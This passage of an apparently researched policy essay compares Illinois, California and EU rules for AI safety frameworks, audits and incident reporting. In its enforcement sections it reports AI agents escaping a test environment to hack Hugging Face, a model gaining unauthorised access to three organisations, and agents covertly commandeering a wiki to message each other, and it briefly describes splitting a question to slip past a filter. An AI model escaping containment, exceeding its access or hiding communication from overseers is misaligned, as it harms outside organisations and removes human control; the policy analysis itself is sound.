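The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer consulting services is excluded. The Act also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically. An auditor who wants next year's contract has an incentive to be lenient, as Coglianese and Lazer describe.

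The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention interviews or the models themselves, so an auditor who wanted to rerun a test would have to argue that access to the model was reasonably necessary.

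The auditor then writes a report that must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- who took part, and any conflicts of interest they had
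- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

"Substantially" leaves room for judgement. If a developer promised four weeks of outside testing and allowed 27 days, most auditors would probably let it pass. The Attorney General could still sue, because the duty to comply with the framework has no such qualification.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The grounds for redaction are much the same as in California. Officials can request access to the report, but only "with redactions", whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see all of it. However, the Illinois Act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through lawsuits.

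The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If a developer skips a promised test in February 2028, the public might not find out until 2029.

Skipping the audit is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A developer that expected a damaging report might prefer to pay the penalty, although the missing report would also attract attention. The Act sets no penalty for receiving a bad report, but a report that describes a broken promise gives the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit. In California, the first sign of a breach would probably have to come from a whistleblower or a journalist.

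### What a compliance audit can establish

An auditor can find out whether the developer did what it said, including whether the testers had four weeks, who approved the release and what results that person had seen. The auditor can also compare the published summary of a risk assessment with the full version and ask whether each redaction was necessary. Readers in California have no such check on redactions.

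An auditor in Illinois does more than one reviewing a climate plan under ESRS E1, where a company that ignored its plan all year can pass if it admits this. In Illinois, ignoring the framework is itself a deviation, which the auditor must report if it is material.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is any good. Suppose a developer's framework reads, "Before each release, two of our staff will spend one day asking the model how to make a dangerous virus. If its instructions are complete and correct, we will add a filter." The staff test a new model this way, and its instructions contain one mistake, which a biology student would notice. The developer therefore releases the model without a filter, keeps careful records and publishes an honest summary. The auditor confirms that the test took place and lasted a full day, and that the right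 manager approved the release. The lead auditor then signs a report that lists no deviations.

A competitor that promised four weeks of outside testing and allowed three would receive a worse report for a model that is probably much safer. Anyone who reads only the summaries would misjudge which model is riskier.

The auditor in this example has few ways to object. The Act calls for recommendations on how to ensure compliance, not on where to set thresholds. It would also be hard to argue that the document is too weak to count as a framework, because it contains a test and a safeguard. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to federal securities law, in that Illinois makes developers disclose information but leaves it to the public and others to judge which models are good or bad.

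*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a compliance audit to a detective who checks only that a suspect's alibi is consistent. The post proposes that outsiders also repeat the developer's capability tests and attack its safeguards. In the example, a second team might have found that the model corrects its own mistake when asked to check its work. That finding would be valuable, but someone would still have to decide how much help with a virus is too much, and none of the three states has done so.

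In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with changes in AI. This is a good argument against writing a test score into a statute, but it is less persuasive against letting an agency set minimum standards and revise them every year, which is closer to what California's officials recommended in November 2026.

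### Whether there are enough auditors

The Illinois Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring such experts. The Act does not specify a licence or official list of auditors, and a column in The Korea Times (2026) says the question the law has left unanswered is who will perform the audits.

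The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that the auditing the law requires does not yet exist as a profession. In Tech Jack Solutions' summary of the objection, there is no standard method, no class of credentialed auditors and no agreement on what evidence is sufficient. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those offer little guidance on how to test a filter on an AI model. It also doesn't specify whether auditors must give limited or reasonable assurance. One auditor might spend a week reading documents and another three months questioning engineers, and both could sign a report that says the developer has substantially complied. The Act also doesn't excuse a developer that can't find a competent auditor by 2028.

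Supporters of audits accept much of this description. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who make extensive use of non-public information. The paper proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. If auditors had to state which level they used, readers could distinguish an audit based on a week of reading from one based on three months of questioning.

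The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, wants evaluation science and best practice to advance in parallel with longer-term standards. That suggests starting audits before the standards are complete. The Illinois audit duty begins almost 18 months after the law was signed and covers only large frontier developers, so there will be few audits. Firms also have little reason to train auditors until a law requires someone to hire them. The first reports will probably be uneven, and it would be unwise to read much into a clean one.

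Competent auditors may be easier to find than independent ones. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, describes how the non-profit evaluator METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI supplied for free, and the model it used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR may well have reached the right conclusions, but it depended on the company it was investigating for both its budget and its main tool.

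People with the relevant expertise also move between developers, research groups and government. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues' report on implementing SB 53, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the Californian agency that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers was at OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but they mean that an Illinois audit team may include somebody who used to work for the developer or hopes to. The Act requires the audit report to disclose such conflicts, but explicitly bans only financial interests between the developer and the auditing organisation.

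One remedy would be for the state to choose the auditor and bill the developer for the audit. Illinois already charges large developers for administering the Act, so this would not require a new kind of payment.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, two months after Illinois passed its law, California's Governor Newsom signed two bills that deal with the supply of auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

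Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations" that can assess AI systems and models. His office describes the scheme as voluntary. The Government Operations Agency, a state body, runs it and has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations, which must show that they have suitable expertise and use credible methods. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, due by 2029, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

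An Illinois developer could choose an organisation that California has certified, which would help it show that its auditor was competent. But the deadline for certification is the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the registry could come a year later. Firms that no government has examined may therefore carry out the first Illinois audits.

Audits under SB 813 could also have gone beyond compliance. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version lists one kind of audit to check whether a system complies with state law and another to assess it against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could have flagged the developer's one-day virus test if the standard required a better one.

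The law firm Cooley sees the audit requirement as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). California's two laws fit that description, but until the state makes verification compulsory, a developer with something to hide can decline to hire a verifier.

### Cost and overlapping laws

Even a computing bill of $400,000 is less than 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the Illinois audit covers. Staff time and auditors' fees would add to the cost, and a thorough audit could also delay a release if engineers had to stop work to answer questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that rigorous audits would bring commercial benefits, because investors and customers could rely more confidently on a developer's safety claims. That benefit depends on the audits being rigorous, and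 the standards for them are still missing.

Companies also face the cost of complying with several states' laws at once. Levi and colleagues call these laws an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that the three laws follow a common model. For frameworks, the second description seems more accurate, since one document can satisfy all three laws if it is detailed enough for New York. Only Illinois adds the cost of an audit. It accepts compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if those rules require equivalent independent audits.

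Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, according to The Korea Times, so two of the companies that will have to pay for audits evidently found the cost acceptable. Their support is weaker evidence that the audits will be demanding, because auditors will check each company only against rules it chose itself.

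## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: a framework given to the regulator

Under the American state laws, a developer publishes its safety framework, with redactions. In the EU, a developer that follows the official Code of Practice sends its full framework to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and publishes a summary only in some cases. The AI Office can also assess whether the framework is good enough, which the state laws mostly leave to readers.

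### A binding duty and a voluntary way to meet it

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 55 does not mention a safety framework or specify how much mitigation is enough.

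The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Signatories can rely on it to do so, although the chapter warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

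A developer that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a developer is expected to explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. This is similar to the UK's comply-or-explain rule for climate reports, except that the AI Office can reject the explanation and impose a fine. A signatory can withdraw at any time but must still comply with Article 55.

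The duties have covered new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, delaying rules for "high-risk" AI systems and banning systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Enforcement of the rules on models still began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Three weeks later, the AI Office was asking developers about Article 55.

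### Writing, following and changing the framework

A signatory must have a "state-of-the-art" framework at least two weeks before it releases its model. The framework sets out how the developer decides whether risks are acceptable, which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, who is responsible, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead. Unlike the state laws, the Code also requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, and to explain the assumptions behind the estimate.

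The developer must then implement the framework. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. The check must cover every departure from the framework and the reasons for it, and include a plan to prevent repeats where they seem likely. The developer does this check itself, whereas Illinois will require an outside auditor.

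The consequences of a breach also differ. A developer that promised four weeks of outside testing and allowed only three has broken the law in California. In the EU it has broken a commitment under the Code, but the Commission can fine it only for breaching the Act, and the developer could argue that three weeks was enough to assess the risk properly. The developer in the Illinois example could carry out its one-day virus test as promised and still breach Article 55, because so short a test may not be a proper assessment.

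When a developer changes its framework, it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it. If a developer cut its outside testing a week before a release, the AI Office would learn of it around the time of the release, while Californian readers might have to wait another three weeks.

### Deciding which risks are acceptable

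The Code requires every signatory to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. Harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights are largely outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

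For each risk, the developer works out how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". The developer then compares the model with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached. The developer therefore has to decide what would count as too dangerous before it has such a model and wants to sell it.

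The comparison must include a safety margin in case the tests understate the danger or users get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer measures how much of the work of making a dangerous virus novices can plan with its model's help, and sets its next tier at 40 per cent. The novices manage 35 per cent, but after earlier models were released, users found better ways to question them, which raised the results by up to 8 percentage points. With a margin of 8 points, the developer must treat the result as 43 per cent and the model as having reached the tier. It must then add the planned safeguards and assess the risk again, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

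The developer, not the Code, set the 40 per cent threshold. It could have chosen 70 per cent, and the same model would have passed easily. But the developer would then have had to justify to the AI Office why a model that helps novices plan more than half of the work poses an acceptable risk.

This comes closer to an adequacy benchmark than anything in the state laws, but it is less independent than the 1.5°C limit. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. A company that keeps using an old test will find that choice harder to defend once others have adopted a better one. If every company uses a weak test, the AI Office has less to compare it with. Even then, the Code also calls for measures suited to the risk and can require methods beyond current practice.

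The Code's state-of-the-art benchmark may also weaken developers' incentive to promise little. Vague wording makes a breach less likely in California, but under the Code it could also make a framework fall short of the state of the art, which would deter developers only if the AI Office noticed and objected.

### The report on each model

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the developer must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead. The report includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples make it harder for a developer to show only reassuring answers. The developer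 also outlines how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it usually has to update the report at least every six months.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. A developer can submit it on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. So officials may start reading about a dangerous model after people are already using it. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that an agency approve the company's rules first.

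The Code normally requires outside testing before release. A developer that uses no independent evaluators has to show either that the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or that it searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In California, the developer could just state that it does not use independent evaluators.

After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can therefore tell the public things that the developer has told only the AI Office.

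### Named managers and incident deadlines

The Code divides responsibility for risk among four roles. A board committee might oversee the company's risk management, while the head of research manages the risks that research creates. A chief risk officer supports and monitors that work, and an internal auditor tells the board whether it is adequate. A company that wants the Code's presumption of compliance on this point must not let its chief risk officer also run research or product development, because someone with a release deadline has a reason to play down a bad test result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) adds a detailed checklist for assigning these roles.

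The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A serious breach of another company's website that injured nobody might go unreported in California, but under the Code the developer would have to report it within five days.

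A case involving OpenAI exposed a gap in these deadlines. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission would not say when. OpenAI publicly confirmed the spring incident on 5 September, after outside researchers had discovered it. Even a two-day deadline is of little use while the developer is unaware of the incident, because it runs only from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

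### Confidential or public

A signatory publishes a summary of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe to one the signatory has already assessed. The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the signatory makes at least the first judgement. EU law requires the AI Office to keep confidential information secret.

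Confidentiality lets a developer tell the regulator things it could not safely publish. Suppose its tests show that a filter fails when a user splits a question about a virus into ten innocent-looking parts. The AI Office needs to know this to judge whether the model should be on the market, but publishing it would teach people how to get past the filter. Confidentiality also keeps a company's plans for the next six months from its competitors. A developer's lawyers have less reason to delete precise promises if shareholders and accident victims cannot easily see them, though the lawyers may still worry about how the AI Office will use them.

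The main drawback of a confidential document is that few people read it. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Publication would also let academics, journalists and rival companies look for weak thresholds, and let customers choose a more careful developer. The wiki case suggests that outsiders can notice things that both the company and the regulator miss, although the researchers in that case found the agents' posts without needing a framework.

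Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that nobody makes developers disclose which of their decisions are partly matters of judgement, such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing. As a middle course, Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would list these choices and make them visible without requiring developers to choose in a particular way. The Code already does some of this by requiring a developer to justify its tiers and record key decisions, but this is for the AI Office's benefit, so the proposal would matter most for readers outside government.

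An open letter from three civil society groups and several researchers, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argues that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify their claims about test results and computing power. Publication would not solve this problem, because a reader can spot a weak threshold but usually can't tell whether a test score is genuine. Officials need access to the model to check the score.

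The Code could require a public summary in every case while letting developers keep dangerous details confidential. This would add little work for the largest developers, since SB 53 already makes them publish a framework, though not necessarily the one they send to Brussels. It would matter more for a European developer whose revenue is below California's $500 million threshold, because that developer can currently decide that publication is unnecessary.

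### Who signed

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories do not make models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has little practical effect on them.

xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported. It therefore accepted the commitments on frameworks and must find other ways to show that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta signed nothing. It considered the Code too restrictive and thought it set Europe "down the wrong path". No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed reported on it, and none of the 21 names on the later list belongs to a major Chinese developer.

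Companies that sign the Code hope for lighter treatment. The Commission has promised to concentrate on checking whether they follow the Code, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that they can also expect smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company can decline, but the prospect of more inspections puts pressure on companies to sign.

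### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In a serious case, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company can also be fined just for refusing to provide information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

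The maximum EU penalty is $1.5 billion for the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue that might lose $100 million in sales by testing for another week. If the chance of detection is again one in ten and the regulator imposes the maximum, the expected penalty is $150 million in the EU, compared with $100,000 in California, so the extra week of testing would be cheaper than the expected EU penalty. The real difference is probably smaller, because the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first breach and would have to prove a breach of the Act.

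The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It questioned companies whether or not they had signed the Code, and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and can consult a panel of 60 independent scientists (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

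The most serious cases so far concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

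On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Critics consider this slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, though the AI Office had then held its powers for only about two months.

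### Models that escape before release

These cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) explains that it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such a failure.

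The Code is broader on this point, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. But if the exemption applies, the Commission may have no breach of the Act to punish, and the commitment would have little legal force. SB 53 covers internal use directly, so a large developer that ignored that part of its framework would break the law even if it never released the model.

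## What AI developers have published and done under these laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules on AI models since August. The framework duties in New York and Illinois have not started, so the record is less than a year long. It also has no comparison group, because the leading American AI developers all became subject to SB 53 on the same day. Economists who studied the UK's emissions rule, by contrast, could compare British companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Most of the AI developers had also written frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 applied. If one of them adds a safeguard in 2026, the reason may be SB 53, but it may also be more capable models or bad publicity.

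### How the frameworks score

Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes and checks its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

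AI safety research is immature, but that explains only part of these low scores. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between such a company and the median was widest in governance, where it would have scored 75 per cent and the median was 20. Appointing an internal auditor requires no new research, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role close to that of a chief risk officer.

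Other gaps are harder to fill. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks used words such as "severe" without tying them to anything measurable. For loss of control over a model, companies typically described research they hoped to do, not safeguards. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development.

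Nearly all these frameworks have the expected headings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies. Nine contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve have some mechanism for accountability. Requiring certain headings, as SB 53 does, would therefore have changed little at most of these companies. The frameworks scored low because of what the companies wrote under the headings.

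The scores measure whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A developer can earn credit for precisely describing a weak one-day virus test, and one that tests thoroughly but publishes little loses marks. The criteria also follow a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos, who worked on the evaluation, and others, so a company that organises its risk management differently may score badly without being less safe. The scores also date quickly, as Anthropic replaced the policy behind its 34 per cent within about two months.

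The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the effectiveness of safety frameworks is uncertain. Few outsiders have assessed whether developers comply with them, partly because most frameworks are recent and little information is public. The frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

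Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that it had written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the Act. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known safety framework, would stay voluntary and describe what Anthropic considered best practice, even where that differed from the law.

OpenAI (2026) did much the same on 28 May. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework alongside it.

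Companies have ordinary reasons for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the document the law requires. OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on how much computing power a model needed. A company may also want to experiment in a voluntary policy without risking a fine if an experiment fails.

But SB 53's duty to comply applies to the framework that a developer publishes under the Act. If the developer's strictest promises are in another document, breaking them may not be a violation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on this issue, Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. Anthropic's own summary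 confirms that the framework has tiers and explains the company's "approach to mitigations", but leaves open how firm that approach is.

Separating the legally required framework from the voluntary policy lets a developer limit its legal exposure without visibly weakening the policy that customers and journalists know. A developer that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could still breach SB 53, which bars false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Illinois's auditors, however, will check compliance with the framework that a developer publishes under the Illinois law.

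### Three thresholds compared

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The table compares OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks with two from voluntary frameworks written before the Act took effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Google DeepMind text, and Gallagher describes the xAI rule.

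| Framework | Threshold | Could an outsider tell that a model had crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | The model removes bottlenecks, for instance by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Sometimes, by testing a released model, but OpenAI could dispute what counts as "reasonably hardened" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Hardly ever, because the answer depends on an estimate of future harm |
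| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | The model lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | Yes, by running the test |

OpenAI's wording describes something a model can do, so a security researcher could test a released model for it. If the researcher got the model to break into a small company's network unaided, OpenAI could answer that the network was poorly defended. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but the framework doesn't include them, and the final decision "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

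Even if all sides agreed that a model had crossed a threshold, that would not prove that OpenAI had breached its framework. In the framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but does not specify which ones each tier requires. It also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. To show that it had broken this commitment, the Attorney General would probably need internal documents in which staff had called the risk too high.

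Google DeepMind's threshold depends on harm instead of capability, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into a common unit. For each type of attack, expected yearly harm is *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that one succeeds and *h* the damage from a success. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5 per cent, the expected harm rises by $80 million to $180 million. An outside body could then compare the increase with a published limit.

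The inputs are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their figures for how much AI adds are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

xAI's rule needed no such estimate, and outsiders quickly caught an apparent breach. According to Gallagher, a week after publishing the rule xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent on MASK. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Under the Act, this argument would have been weak unless the framework contained an exception for coding models. A later xAI model scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. A number makes a breach easy to see, but it does not make the limit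 a sensible one, and few people would consider a model safe because it lies only 49 per cent of the time.

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that an earlier version named cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and that the February 2026 version omits the subject. Anthropic's legal compliance framework is broader here because it covers cyber offence.

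### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group argued that a "High" rating required safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

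OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had also stated this in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though the company acknowledged that it could not measure this ability definitively and relied on indirect tests.

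Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already had the world's top scores on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

The timing of the clarification could matter legally. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI did not change the framework. If the report narrowed the promise, that was probably a material change, which SB 53 required OpenAI to publish and justify. In that case, the old promise may still have applied on the day of the release.

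The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether the state had accepted OpenAI's reading, was still examining it, or had never examined it.

OpenAI's caution may also have created the problem. OpenAI wrote in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the "High" threshold but was treating it as if it had. A developer that waited for proof would not have faced a dispute over these safeguards. Lawyers have a reason to advise against a cautious rating if it creates legal duties.

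The framework OpenAI published in May describes this level of cyber capability in nearly the same words but omits the specific safeguards at issue in February, so a similar complaint would now be harder to bring under SB 53. Public sources do not show whether the complaint influenced that drafting.

Gallagher describes a second dispute, over an update to Google's Gemini 3 "Deep Think" on 12 February. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to carry out new risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". It first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had carried out additional ones. If it had, it may well have kept that promise. But SB 53 also requires a public report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A week later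 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model from the start. If Gallagher is right, Google may have published the report a week late.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

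The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The second includes protecting model weights against theft by governments, which Anthropic had previously promised for more capable models. Anthropic will now make a considerable effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

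Anthropic also raised the threshold at which its models' ability to do AI research triggers a response. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model could do all of a junior researcher's work and still fall far short of this threshold.

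In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it publishes a report on overall risk, which also covers some models that only its own staff use. Outside experts review these reports in certain circumstances, which Williams and Freund consider narrow.

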